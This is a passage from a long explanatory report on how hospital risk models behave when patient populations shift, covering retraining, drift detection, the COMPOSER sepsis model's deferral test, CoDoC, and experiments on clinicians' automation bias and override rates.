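Even recalibration requires many outcomes. At the later death rate, each group of 2,000 patients included about 220 deaths. Northwell's hospitals could record that many quickly, but the Munich hospital that recorded 11 postoperative deaths a month would have needed 20 months.

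### The risk of learning from abnormal months

A model retrained during a crisis may perform badly when the crisis ends. Guan and colleagues describe "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model updated on new patients loses what it had learned about earlier ones. Subasri and colleagues saw this when they trained the model for too long during updates. In April 2020, hospitals had few patients recovering from planned surgery, so a model retrained mainly on that month's data might have performed poorly on such patients once planned surgery resumed.

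Keeping older data in the training set can help, but there is no general rule for how much to keep. Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023), in *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*, tested this on six sources of medical data, two of which covered COVID-19 patients. At each point, they trained one model on all the data so far and another on only the four most recent periods, then tested both on later patients. Using all the data was often best, but in some datasets the recent data worked better. A hospital could run the same comparison on its own records before deciding how much older data to keep.

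The number of outcomes available for retraining probably matters too. Continual retraining worked for the nausea calculator, but early retraining seemed to harm the Munich model of deaths after surgery. Nausea is far more common than death and appears soon after an operation, so each update can draw on more outcomes.

Retraining can also make a successful model worse. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, flagged patients have a 40% risk without help and a 20% risk once staff respond. A model retrained after staff began responding would learn the 20% figure. It might then stop flagging some of these patients, and they would lose the care that had lowered their risk.

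### Too many harmless alarms

The main objection to the Toronto approach is that a two-sample test responds to any change, and most changes do no harm. If the team had run its test every day for the 18 months of the simulation at the 5% level, it could have expected false alarms on about 27 days even if nothing had changed. At the 1% level, it could have expected about five. Larger samples make this problem worse in one respect, because they make even trivial differences statistically significant. Data teams, like nurses, can tire of false alarms, and Davis and colleagues warn that such signals may also trigger unnecessary updates.

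Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) offer a partial answer in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*. Their method generates many alternative versions of a model that are all consistent with its training data. It then measures how often each version disagrees with the main model and records the highest rate. Repeating this on ordinary patients shows how much disagreement is normal. Once the model is in use, the method signals a problem only if the disagreement on new patients is unusually high, for example above 95% of the normal values. The reasoning is that where the versions disagree, the training data did not settle the answer, so the main model is more likely to be wrong. The method raises no alarm if new patients differ from earlier ones but the versions still agree about them.

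The researchers, two of whom had also worked on the Toronto study, tested the method on internal medicine patients using the same outcome, death within 14 days. A model trained on data from before 2018 lost little or no accuracy in the following half-years, and the method raised few false alarms. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and applied it to older ones, accuracy fell clearly, and the method detected the change. The first model's steady accuracy is another reason to doubt the gain of 0.44 in the Toronto study, since a model that has barely declined has little to gain from retraining. However, the two studies may not have covered the same months.

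The method is unreliable with small samples. On a heart disease dataset in which the model was known to perform worse, it detected the problem 69% of the time with 50 patients and 25% with 20, and the results varied widely between runs. It can also miss a harmful shift that does not increase disagreement. Nguyen and colleagues say this is more likely if the original model was poorly trained. No method that uses only inputs and predictions can detect a pure concept shift.

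Hospitals can't easily apply this method to a model they have bought, because it requires training the model in a particular way. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI describes an alternative for a program that looks for brain bleeds on scans. Without access to the program's inner workings, this method compares the program's answer with those of five other models and treats disagreement as a sign of uncertainty.

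Another approach tests directly for harm. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a test designed to raise an alarm only if a model's average error has risen too far above its original level. The test limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period. Prediction-powered methods generally combine a few confirmed outcomes with many predicted ones, so a hospital using one would still have to wait for some outcomes to be confirmed.

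*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) reviews several of these newer methods, including the one by Nguyen and colleagues, and criticizes them for not specifying what an organization should do after an alarm. Nguyen and colleagues do suggest that a hospital committee could review the alarms and then order a closer audit or retrain the model. But they let each hospital decide how much data to collect before each test, and therefore how many false alarms its staff must investigate.

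## The San Diego sepsis model: a model that can decline to predict

The Toronto detector compares groups of patients, so it can signal a shift only after enough unusual patients have arrived, and the signal does not show which patients' predictions to distrust. COMPOSER, a sepsis model from the University of California San Diego (UCSD), applies a similar check to one patient at a time. If a patient's record differs too much from those the model was trained on, it labels the patient "indeterminate" and gives no prediction, leaving the judgment to the clinician. This approach, called deferral, suits occasional unusual patients, but in a pandemic a large share of patients can look unusual in the same week.

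### How the test works

*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a model trained on emergency and intensive care patients at UCSD and tested there and at Emory University Hospital in Atlanta. The records covered 515,720 patients. Every hour, the model estimates a patient's risk of sepsis from 40 inputs, including vital signs, blood results and age.

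The first step deals with old results. The model multiplies each result by a weight that shrinks as the result ages:

weight = 2 × (1 − 1 / (1 + exp(−a² × hours / 24)))

A fresh result has a weight of 1. If *a* is 1, the weight is 0.54 after one day and 0.24 after two. Training sets a separate *a* for each measurement, so some results fade faster than others. The model expresses each result as a distance from the average, so a result drifts toward the average as its weight falls. Penn's cancer model also filled gaps with typical values, and then rated untested patients as low-risk. COMPOSER has a further step that can stop such a record from getting a score.

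In that step, a neural network condenses the record into 40 numbers, and the model compares them with two stored sets of past patients, one with sepsis and one without. The method, called conformal prediction, starts with a measure of strangeness. Here that measure is based on the similarity between two patients' numbers, which is 1 when the numbers follow the same pattern and 0 when the patterns are unrelated. A patient's strangeness is the negative of the sum of her similarities to all the others in the set, so a higher value means a stranger patient.

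The model then ranks the new patient against the stored ones:

p = (stored patients at least as strange as the new one) / (all stored patients)

A low p-value means that very few stored patients are as unusual as the new patient. COMPOSER gives her a sepsis score if her p-value is above 0.05 for either set of stored patients, and otherwise labels her indeterminate.

### A worked example

Suppose the sepsis set holds 20 past patients. Adding 20 to every strangeness value leaves the ranking unchanged and makes 0 mean "identical to everyone else". The stored values, in order, are:

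1.4, 1.7, 1.9, 2.1, 2.2, 2.4, 2.5, 2.7, 2.9, 3.0, 3.2, 3.4, 3.7, 3.9, 4.2, 4.6, 5.0, 5.6, 6.5, 8.1

Three new patients arrive.

| | Patient A | Patient B | Patient C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangeness, sepsis set | 4.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Stored patients at least as strange | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| p-value, sepsis set | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| p-value, non-sepsis set | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Result | Scored | Scored | Indeterminate |

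Patient A resembles past sepsis patients, and patient B resembles past patients without sepsis. Patient C resembles neither group, so the model gives her no score. (In the real calculation, the stored values also move slightly with each new patient, because she joins the group they are compared with.)

The test has two weaknesses. The similarity measure uses the pattern of the 40 numbers but ignores their overall size, so it treats a patient whose numbers are all three times as large as a stored patient's as identical to that patient. The test also can't detect pure concept shift, so a COVID-19 patient whose record looks like bacterial sepsis will pass easily.

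### How often the model withholds a prediction

Shashikumar and colleagues counted withheld predictions by the hour, since a patient can be indeterminate at noon and get a score at one o'clock.

| Share of hourly predictions withheld | Patients without sepsis | Patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 24.6–27.8% | 12.4–13.9% |
| Emergency departments | 13.6–16.1% | 6.5–9.9% |

In the median group of patients, the model withheld every prediction during the relevant hours for only 1.1% of those with sepsis.

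These rates are higher than the cut-off might suggest. If the stored records were a large random sample of past patients, only about 5% of similar new patients would fall below 0.05. But the researchers chose records for their completeness and for how well the model had predicted them, with more weight on catching sepsis than on avoiding false alarms. Many ordinary patients, especially those with few test results, are probably unlike the chosen records. An indeterminate label therefore doesn't mean that a patient has a rare or new disease, and a hospital would need to know its usual rate of indeterminate labels before it could recognize an abnormal one.

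The gain in accuracy is less clear. At Emory's intensive care units, COMPOSER raised 0.043 false alarms per patient per hour, compared with 0.296 for a simpler neural network. Yet the reported PPVs were nearly equal, at 24.3% for COMPOSER and 23.0% for the simpler network. If the two comparisons count alarms in the same way, they cannot both be right, because a model with so many more false alarms would have a much lower PPV. The simpler network also lacked COMPOSER's method of weighting old results, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of withholding predictions.

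COMPOSER also had far fewer false alarms than the Epic sepsis model in UCSD's intensive care units. In the emergency departments, where the hospital later used COMPOSER, the false alarm rates were almost the same (0.047 and 0.050). Epic's model had a higher PPV there (35.9% compared with 20.8%), but it missed more sepsis, which was present or developing in 3.2% of the hours it did not flag, compared with 0.5% for COMPOSER.

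None of this tested the model on COVID-19, because the latest patients in the 2021 study entered the hospital in February 2020, weeks before the first wave. The study shows that COMPOSER continued to perform well across pre-pandemic years and across hospitals, but it does not show how many COVID-19 patients the model would have labeled indeterminate.

### What the nurse sees

UCSD switched on COMPOSER's alerts in its two emergency departments in December 2022. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) explain in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* that an alert appears when a nurse opens the chart of a patient whose score is above the threshold. The alert lists the main reasons for the score, and the nurse can reply that she suspects no infection, treatment is under way, or she will notify a doctor immediately.

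The study's main text describes no message for an indeterminate patient. As far as it shows, the nurse sees nothing, just as she does when a patient's risk is low, so she would not know that the model had made no prediction. Shashikumar and colleagues noted in 2021 that it was not obvious how staff should treat indeterminate and low-risk patients differently. They suggested sorting indeterminate patients by how much data was missing and by the score they would have received, and then recommending an action such as more blood tests. According to EMS1, a news site for ambulance staff, COMPOSER's developers later planned to let the program seek more data when it had too little for a prediction.

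UC San Diego Health (2024) told the public that the system sends no alert if other conditions explain the pattern with higher confidence. However, the published test checks only whether a patient resembles the stored ones, and does not look for other conditions.

### Deaths before and after

*Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems*, a commentary on the UCSD results, points out that few risk models get as far as a study of patients' outcomes. Boussina and colleagues compared 5,065 sepsis patients from the 705 days before the alerts began with 1,152 from the 145 days after. Hospital mortality was 10.3% before and 9.5% after. The share of patients who received the full recommended set of sepsis treatments rose from 48.3% to 53.4%.

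Mortality fell by 0.8 percentage points after the alerts were introduced, a drop well within the range of chance for groups of this size. The study's main result is a larger reduction of 1.9 points (plausible range 0.3 to 3.5), or about 22 lives, which the researchers credit to the alerts. They compared actual mortality with the 11.4% they estimated would have occurred without the alerts, using a statistical model of earlier trends, the season and the mix of patients. More than half of the 1.9-point reduction is therefore a predicted rise that did not happen.

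The number of sepsis patients also rose, from 7.2 a day to 7.9. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians took blood cultures and gave antibiotics for at least four days. If the alerts led doctors to do this for more patients with mild infections, those patients would have entered the count and lowered the death rate. Deaths per day barely changed, at about 0.74 before and 0.75 after. But winter infections could also explain the extra patients, and patients in the two periods were equally ill on the study's measures when sepsis began.

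The number of alerts is another reason to doubt that the program saved 22 lives. There were 235 alerts a month, or about 1,120 in all. At the PPV of 20% to 25% that the team reports elsewhere, only 220 to 280 would have been for patients with sepsis, of whom about 25 to 32 would have been expected to die. The alerts would have had to prevent roughly two thirds or more of these deaths to save 22 lives. That many lives could have been saved only if the flagged patients were much sicker than average or if, as Boussina and colleagues suggest, the program made staff more alert to sepsis in general.

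Mortality fell clearly at only one of the two hospitals, and the study had no comparison department without the alerts. The period before the alerts began also included major waves of COVID-19. The researchers adjusted for patients' infection status but did not report results for COVID-19 patients separately. They did not compare COMPOSER with a version that never withholds a prediction. The program may well have helped patients, but the study can't show that withholding predictions was the reason.

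### A rule learned from past cases

COMPOSER defers when a patient looks unfamiliar, whether or not a clinician would do better. A system from Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind, called CoDoC, instead learns from past cases whether the model or the clinician is more reliable at a given score. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, designed it for medical images. It needs three facts about each past case: the model's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis. Leaving aside an adjustment for how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm, the rule is to defer at score z if

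P(clinician is right, given z) > P(model is right, given z)

There may be few past cases at any one score, so CoDoC smooths the estimates across neighboring scores. It usually accepts the model's answer when the score is very low or very high and defers in between (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023, *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*).

In a simulation on mammograms from 25,856 British women, CoDoC found as many cancers as the usual system of two readers, with 25% fewer false positives. It cut the number of readings per case from 2.1 to 0.7. For tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh, it improved three of five commercial programs. The other two were so much better than the radiologists that deferring cases could add almost nothing. These tests all used old records, and no clinician received a deferred case.

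The rule can fail when patients change, because both probabilities are based on past patients. The table below shows hypothetical figures for a sepsis model with scores from 0 to 1, before and after a new virus arrives.

| Score | Model right, before | Clinician right, before | Learned rule | Model right, after | Clinician right, after | Better choice, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 97% | 94% | Accept | 95% | 88% | Accept |
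| 0.2 to 0.8 | 65% | 80% | Defer | 60% | 70% | Defer |
| Above 0.8 | 90% | 85% | Accept | 55% | 75% | Defer |

Because of COVID-19, many patients without a bacterial infection get high scores. The rule depends only on the score and still counts 0.9 as reliable, so it keeps accepting the model's predictions for these patients, for whom they have become least accurate. COMPOSER's test might flag some of these patients if the rest of their records looked unusual.

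CoDoC worked at a new hospital after the team relearned its deferral rule from local cases. A breast cancer model became less accurate at an American screening center whose data it had not been trained on, but CoDoC still outperformed both the model and the human readers. As few as 40 local cases were enough for some improvement, so relearning can be quick if diagnoses come quickly. Relearning also requires clinicians' independent opinions, which a hospital stops collecting wherever it accepts the model's answer without a second look. To keep the rule up to date, the hospital would have to keep asking clinicians to judge a sample of the cases the model handles.

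Hospitals face a related problem when they use conformal methods to promise a limit on errors. *CARE* (2026) describes a safety layer that limits how often AI-written medical summaries leave out important facts. When the researchers applied thresholds set on one dataset to another, the error rate stayed within the 15% limit in 19 of 20 cases and reached 15.5% in the other. These results are encouraging, but the formal guarantee no longer applied, and the researchers advise recalibrating for each new setting.

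### Deferring to another model

Some newer systems send difficult cases to a second model instead of to staff. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes adding a language model to COMPOSER. When the sepsis score is between 0.5 and 0.75, where false alarms are common, the language model searches the doctors' notes for signs of sepsis and of 18 conditions that resemble it, including COVID-19. The system then sends an alert only if sepsis is among the five most likely explanations and the notes suggest a bacterial infection.

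The team ran the system on 754 visits to UCSD's emergency departments in May and June 2024 without showing staff the alerts. Its PPV was 58.2%, compared with 25.1% for COMPOSER alone, and sensitivity was unchanged at 70.8%. But the scoring favored the new system. An alert for a patient with sepsis counted as correct if sepsis was among the top five explanations, while an alert for a patient without sepsis counted as false only if sepsis ranked first. The study therefore left out some false alarms that nurses would have received.

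This design spares staff the extra work, but its list of conditions is fixed. In February 2020, COVID-19 would not have been on it.

Two recent studies also used existing records. *L2D-Clinical* (2026) trained a small text classifier to pass cases to a language model. On one task, the classifier sent 16.8% of cases to the language model, and the two together slightly outperformed the language model alone. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* reports a system for grading liver scarring that reduced the need for radiologists' assessments by 74% to 92%.

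In these studies, no deferred cases went to staff treating real patients. How staff respond to deferrals matters. In an experiment with written cases, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) found that clinicians left more conditions untreated when a model deferred to them than when they worked without a model (*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*).

### When many patients look strange at once

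Deferral also takes up clinicians' time. In *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, a program that identified patients' existing illnesses had to defer 49% to 54% of cases to raise its F1 score, which combines sensitivity and PPV, from 0.70 to 0.82. A hospital can plan for a steady number of deferrals, but a sudden increase is harder to manage because whatever makes patients unfamiliar to the model may also be filling the wards and making staff ill.

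In a hypothetical ward area with 100 patients and 20 nurses, the model normally withholds a prediction for 20% of patients, and a nurse spends 10 minutes per shift checking each of them. A new disease then affects 40 of the 100 patients. The model withholds predictions for 80% of those 40, and a quarter of the nurses are off sick. These figures are assumptions, since nobody has published how often COMPOSER withholds predictions for COVID-19 patients.

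| | Ordinary week | Surge |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred patients with the new disease | 0 | 32 |
| Other deferred patients | 20 | 12 |
| All deferred patients | 20 | 44 |
| Time for checks per shift | 3 h 20 min | 7 h 20 min |
| Nurses on duty | 20 | 15 |
| Time per nurse | 10 min | 29 min |

The number of deferred patients slightly more than doubles, but the work per nurse almost triples. If the hospital instead hid the deferrals from nurses, it would remove the extra work but also the protection, because nobody would know that the model had not assessed 44 patients.

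Lowering the cut-off from 0.05 to 0.01 would reduce the number of deferred patients, but the model would then score some of the most unusual ones, which the test is meant to prevent.

### From deferral to a pause

A rising deferral rate can also warn a hospital that the whole model needs attention. Shashikumar and colleagues suggest using weekly or monthly rates to trigger a planned response, such as retraining. The rate does not depend on outcomes, and a hospital can follow it on a control chart. If each of the 100 patients has a 20% chance of deferral, the standard deviation is

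√(100 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 4 patients

An upper limit three standard deviations above the average would be 32 deferred patients. In the example, each patient with the new disease who replaces an ordinary one adds 0.6 expected deferrals, so the count would reach the limit when about 20 of the 100 patients had the disease, well before the peak. A monthly count could come too late in a surge as fast as the one in Epic's sepsis alerts.

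UCSD's published monitoring plan relies on other measures. Boussina and colleagues describe a dashboard that checks whether the median of each input stays within limits, and a review of sensitivity and PPV every two weeks. Poor performance triggers retraining, which had not been needed by the time of their report.

The case for pausing the alerts for everyone is that deferral assumes the model still works for the remaining patients, and that assumption weakens as unusual patients become more common. In the example, 8 of the 40 patients with the new disease pass the test and make up one in seven of the 56 patients who still get scores. Changes in testing and treatment may also have made the scores less reliable for patients who look familiar. If the hospital paused the alerts, nurses could do regular rounds with a simple score such as NEWS instead of checking 44 patients one by one.

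But a pause stops the model from scoring the 48 ordinary patients it can still handle, which is a loss if the alerts help. The deferral rate may also have risen only because a laboratory feed has failed. A sensible trigger would therefore start an urgent review, and the hospital would pause the model by default if staff couldn't find a fixable cause or keep up with the checks.

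## Experiments on whether clinicians notice a wrong model

COMPOSER can withhold a doubtful prediction, but most hospital risk models always give a score, and staff have to judge whether it makes sense. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, the 2021 letter that made Michigan's pause famous, Samuel Finlayson and colleagues asked whether clinicians are prepared to recognize when a model stops working reliably. Experiments suggest that they often are not, at least when they judge one patient at a time. Staff are more likely to notice a surge in alerts, but they have almost no chance of noticing when a model fails to send one.

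### Who should watch for what

This table condenses a checklist by Finlayson and colleagues that divides the work between frontline staff and the governance committee that oversees a hospital's models.

| What may have changed | Committee's task | Frontline staff's task |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment or software | Check the model's inputs before and after the change | Flag new documentation templates and wrongly matched inputs |
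| Patients | Track the mix of patients and the model's accuracy in each group | Report patients unlike those the service usually sees |
| Treatment | Monitor accuracy and calibration | Flag risks that have become consistently too high or too low |
| A new disease or other unexpected event | Monitor performance and keep channels open for reports | Flag models that the event may affect |
| How far staff rely on the model | Train staff and check for too much or too little reliance | Know the model's intended use and watch for their own biases |

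The committee should also make it easy to report a concern, and let the person who reported it know what happened next.

Some of these tasks suit frontline staff. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues cite research in *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* showing that for up to 86% of laboratory tests, the timing of the order was more useful for prediction than the result. If a hospital adds such a test to a standard set of orders, scores may rise even though patients are no sicker, and the nurse who draws the extra blood knows about the change on the first day.

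Finding out that a model consistently overestimates risk is much harder, because someone has to compare many predictions with outcomes. A ward nurse looks after a few patients at a time and may never learn what happened to them. The letter contains no evidence that frontline staff can detect this kind of error.

### Clinicians given a biased model

In a randomized experiment published in JAMA in 2023, a University of Michigan team led by Sarah Jabbour tested how clinicians respond to a faulty model. The Hospitalist reports that 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 states completed an online survey between April 2022 and January 2023. Each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including examination findings, blood results and chest X-rays. For each case, they judged separately whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure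 or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). They had no help with the first two cases, saw a model's predictions for the next six, and received advice from a hypothetical colleague for the last.

Some predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and others from models that the team had deliberately biased. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the participants, chosen at random, also saw an explanation, a heatmap showing which parts of the X-ray the model had relied on. For a biased model, the heatmap highlighted something irrelevant, such as low bone density.

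Without any help, participants got 73% of the diagnoses right. The table shows how that changed, in percentage points.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Without explanations, the biased models did about four times as much harm as the accurate model did good, so biased predictions for one patient in five would roughly cancel out the benefit of accurate predictions for the other four. With explanations, the harm was about twice the benefit, so biased predictions for one patient in three would be enough to cancel out the benefit to the other two. Most of the additional mistakes with biased predictions were diagnoses of conditions the patients did not have.

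The explanations did not significantly reduce the harm, although the team had made them obviously wrong and expected participants to notice. Explanations might help even less in a pandemic. If the explanation for a sepsis alert on a COVID-19 patient was fever, a doctor would find it medically sensible, even though fever had become weaker evidence of bacterial sepsis.

### Hiding the wrong predictions

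In their 2025 follow-up, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether hiding wrong predictions would solve the problem. They gave 259 clinicians in nine states three cases without a model and six with one. In three of those six, the model was wrong about at least one condition. One randomly chosen group saw every prediction. The other group saw a message that the model "defers to you" instead of each wrong prediction. The results below cover only the conditions where the model was wrong or its prediction was withheld.

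| | No model | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatment given (false positive rate) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatment not given (false negative rate) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding wrong predictions prevented the extra unnecessary treatment but not the extra missed treatment. Participants may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it didn't mean this. The experiment also favored deferral, because the team used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, while a real hospital would have to guess which ones were wrong.

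When the model's predictions were wrong, accuracy fell by 18 points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants and by 10 points among physicians. When the model deferred, the false negative rate rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice and by 2 points among those who had. The team did not test whether these differences were statistically significant, and the experienced users were also older and more likely to be physicians.

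### Trust built on a good record

In a hospital, a model may fail after months of working well, when staff have learned to rely on it. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026) describes an experiment closer to this situation, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Among very experienced readers it fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it.

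*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025) found smaller effects, with wrong feedback lowering accuracy by 9.6% among radiography students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers. Clinicians' confidence is also a poor indicator of whether a tool is wrong. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026), participants were 62.5% accurate when a tool suggested the right diagnosis and 40.0% accurate when it suggested the wrong one, but their confidence did not follow the tool's accuracy.

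All these results come from test cases, so they can't show how often staff would be misled at work. A doctor on a ward can examine the patient again and has more reason to be careful, but is also busier and more likely to be interrupted. The experiments measured whether people were misled in their diagnoses and treatment decisions, but not how many would have reported the model.

### Wrong advice from language models

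Language models give advice in fluent prose, which could make errors harder to spot. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) if they wished. One group received error-free suggestions, while the other received some suggestions with serious errors that the researchers had inserted. The second group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

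About 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the errors did not noticeably put people off using it. The trial can't show whether the course helped, because everyone had taken it, but 20 hours of training was not enough to protect them from the errors.

The same researchers then tested a change to the interface in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained serious errors. The treatment group was told how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark. They also saw an accuracy rating for each recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic light and based on the average judgment of three other language models. The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the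 group that saw the recommendations alone (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9).

These results are encouraging, but neither cue would be reliable in a sudden shift. A benchmark result from before the shift could lead physicians to trust the model too much afterward. The traffic light works only if the other models detect the error. Qazi and colleagues inserted the errors on purpose, so another model had a fair chance of detecting them. In early 2020, several models trained on earlier medical knowledge could all have misclassified COVID-19 as another illness, which would have produced a green light.

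### Whether warnings and practice help

A simple warning may help too. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), participants classified images of tissue samples with help from a biased AI. Warnings about its errors made them less likely to adopt its bias. The researchers invented both the diseases and the images so that nobody could use prior knowledge, which makes the result hard to apply to experienced doctors.

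More medical training seems to protect clinicians from automation bias, although hospitals can't quickly make their staff more senior. The evidence is also thin. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) found much lower odds of automation bias among more senior residents in breast imaging, but the study had only 20 participants.

*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (2026) recommends having staff practice in simulations where the model's advice is deliberately wrong, and asking clinicians to make their own assessment before they see the model's. Both ideas are sensible, and the second also gives the hospital an independent opinion to compare with the model's. But the extra assessment takes time, which is scarce in a surge.

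### What a clinician can see

Even a perfectly alert clinician has little to go on with one patient. Suppose a doctor gets 73% of yes-or-no diagnoses right, as in the first Michigan experiment, a model gets 75% right, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, the chance that the model is the one that is wrong is

(0.73 × 0.25) / (0.73 × 0.25 + 0.27 × 0.75) = 47%

The disagreement between the clinician and the model is therefore almost no evidence of which one is right. It is even less evidence of whether the model has changed, since a working model also makes mistakes.

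One way to measure how strongly an observation suggests that a model's behavior has changed is to take the chance of seeing it if the behavior has changed and divide that by the chance of seeing it if nothing has changed. A ratio near 1 means the observation provides almost no evidence. The first row below assumes that the Epic sepsis model's PPV fell by half, from 12% to 6%. The second uses the share of patients with sepsis alerts at the 24 hospitals, which was 9% before the pandemic and 21% three weeks into it. The last two use the Penn cancer model's figures.

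| Observation | Chance if nothing has changed | Chance after the change | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One false sepsis alert | 88% | 94% | 1.1 |
| Alerts for 6 of a ward's 30 patients in one day | 3% | 18% | 5.4 |
| One cancer visit without a flag | 65% | 72% | 1.1 |
| One death the model failed to predict | 41% | 57.5% | 1.4 |

A doctor who thinks there is a 5% chance that the model's behavior has changed should still put it at about 5% after one false alert. After the day with six alerts, the estimate should rise to 22%. If three wards had such a day and their alerts were independent, the estimate should rise to 89%. It should be lower in practice, because wards in one hospital aren't fully independent. A bad week of influenza, for example, can affect all of them. Reports from several wards are still much stronger evidence than one nurse's impression.

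A flood of alerts shows that something has changed, but the change may be in the patients rather than the model. Missing alerts are much harder to notice, as they were in Penn's cancer clinics.

### Ignoring a model and reporting it

A nurse who thinks an alert is wrong can dismiss it in a second, which protects the patient from unnecessary treatment but leaves the committee unaware of the problem. Reporting it takes longer and mainly benefits other people's patients, so staff are likely to report least when they are busiest, which is also when too many alerts are most likely. Michigan's nurses did complain in 2020, but only after the alerts had become a burden.

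Alert fatigue makes a wrong model even harder to notice, because someone who dismisses every alert no longer sees whether today's are worse than last month's. *NAVIGATE‐AI Nursing Framework* (2026) cites research in which accurate tools brought no benefit if they disrupted nurses' work or added to alert fatigue. Keeping alerts low in ordinary times therefore also helps staff detect a failure.

Duke University Hospital sends notifications from its deterioration model to one charge nurse on its patient response team. DIHI, Duke's health innovation institute, reports 3,966 notifications for 1,437 hospital stays, or almost three per stay. The hospital first ran the model silently for a year, and limits repeat notifications with a six-hour snooze. A nurse who receives notifications from several units can notice a general rise that staff on any one ward would not see, but the hospital then depends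 on one busy person to spot it.

### Override rates as a warning

A hospital can also learn from alerts that nobody reports by counting how often staff override them. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* (2026) recommends tracking override rates along with the number of alerts and staff response times. Hospitals can get these figures immediately, without data on patients' outcomes.

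A rising override rate can mean that more alerts are wrong, but it can also mean that staff are too busy to respond, that new staff don't trust the model, or that correct alerts arrive after treatment has begun. A low rate doesn't necessarily mean that the model is right. In the experiments, many clinicians accepted wrong advice, which would have kept their override rate low.

Habitual dismissal can hide a real change. Suppose staff dismiss a fixed share of alerts without looking and judge the rest correctly. Then

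override rate = 1 − (share judged × PPV)

The table shows what happens at 100 alerts a week if the model's PPV falls from 20% to 10%.

| | Staff judge every alert | Staff dismiss 80% without looking |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate before | 80% | 96% |
| Override rate after | 90% | 98% |
| Normal week-to-week variation (standard deviation) | 4 points | 2 points |
| Rise compared with normal variation | 2.5 times | 1 time |

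The rise would stand out within a week or two on a ward where staff judge every alert, but on the other ward it would look like an ordinary fluctuation, even though the model had deteriorated just as much.

Hospital data on whether clinicians notice a wrong model are scarce, and the best available results are discouraging. *Validation is not enough* followed four AI systems at a medical center in St. Petersburg, Russia, for 18 to 24 months. Two systems, for deterioration and sepsis, had records of how often staff acknowledged or overrode alerts. The calibration slopes of both, which should be 1, fell from about 1.0 to 0.7, meaning that their predictions had come to exaggerate the differences in risk between patients.

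Staff responses were barely related to this decline. Their standardized coefficients, which measure the strength of the link on a common scale, were −0.07 and −0.06, neither clearly different from zero. The coefficients for missing inputs were −0.42 and −0.38, so counting missing data would have given a much better warning than counting overrides. However, the study combined acknowledgments and overrides in one measure, and the decline was gradual. Override rates might work better in a sudden surge, when staff have had no time to get used to the change.

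The dismissal rate would be easier to interpret if staff chose a reason code each time they dismissed an alert. UCSD's nurses can already answer a sepsis alert by indicating that they suspect no infection or that treatment is under way. A rise in "no infection" answers suggests false alarms, while a rise in "under treatment" answers suggests that alerts are coming too late. A third option, "no time to assess", would separate a staffing problem from a problem with the model. Tired staff may click whichever option comes first, so the committee should check a sample of dismissed alerts against the patients' records.

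Neither overrides nor reason codes can reveal patients the model has missed, because staff can't override an alert that never appeared.

### Calling the response team automatically

If staff ignore correct alerts, a hospital can send the alerts to someone else. *A model-based cost-utility analysis of an automated notification system for deteriorating patients* (2024) argues that most failures to rescue patients involve relying on one person at the bedside to raise the alarm. Safety-critical industries avoid this reliance with a second system that works if the first fails.

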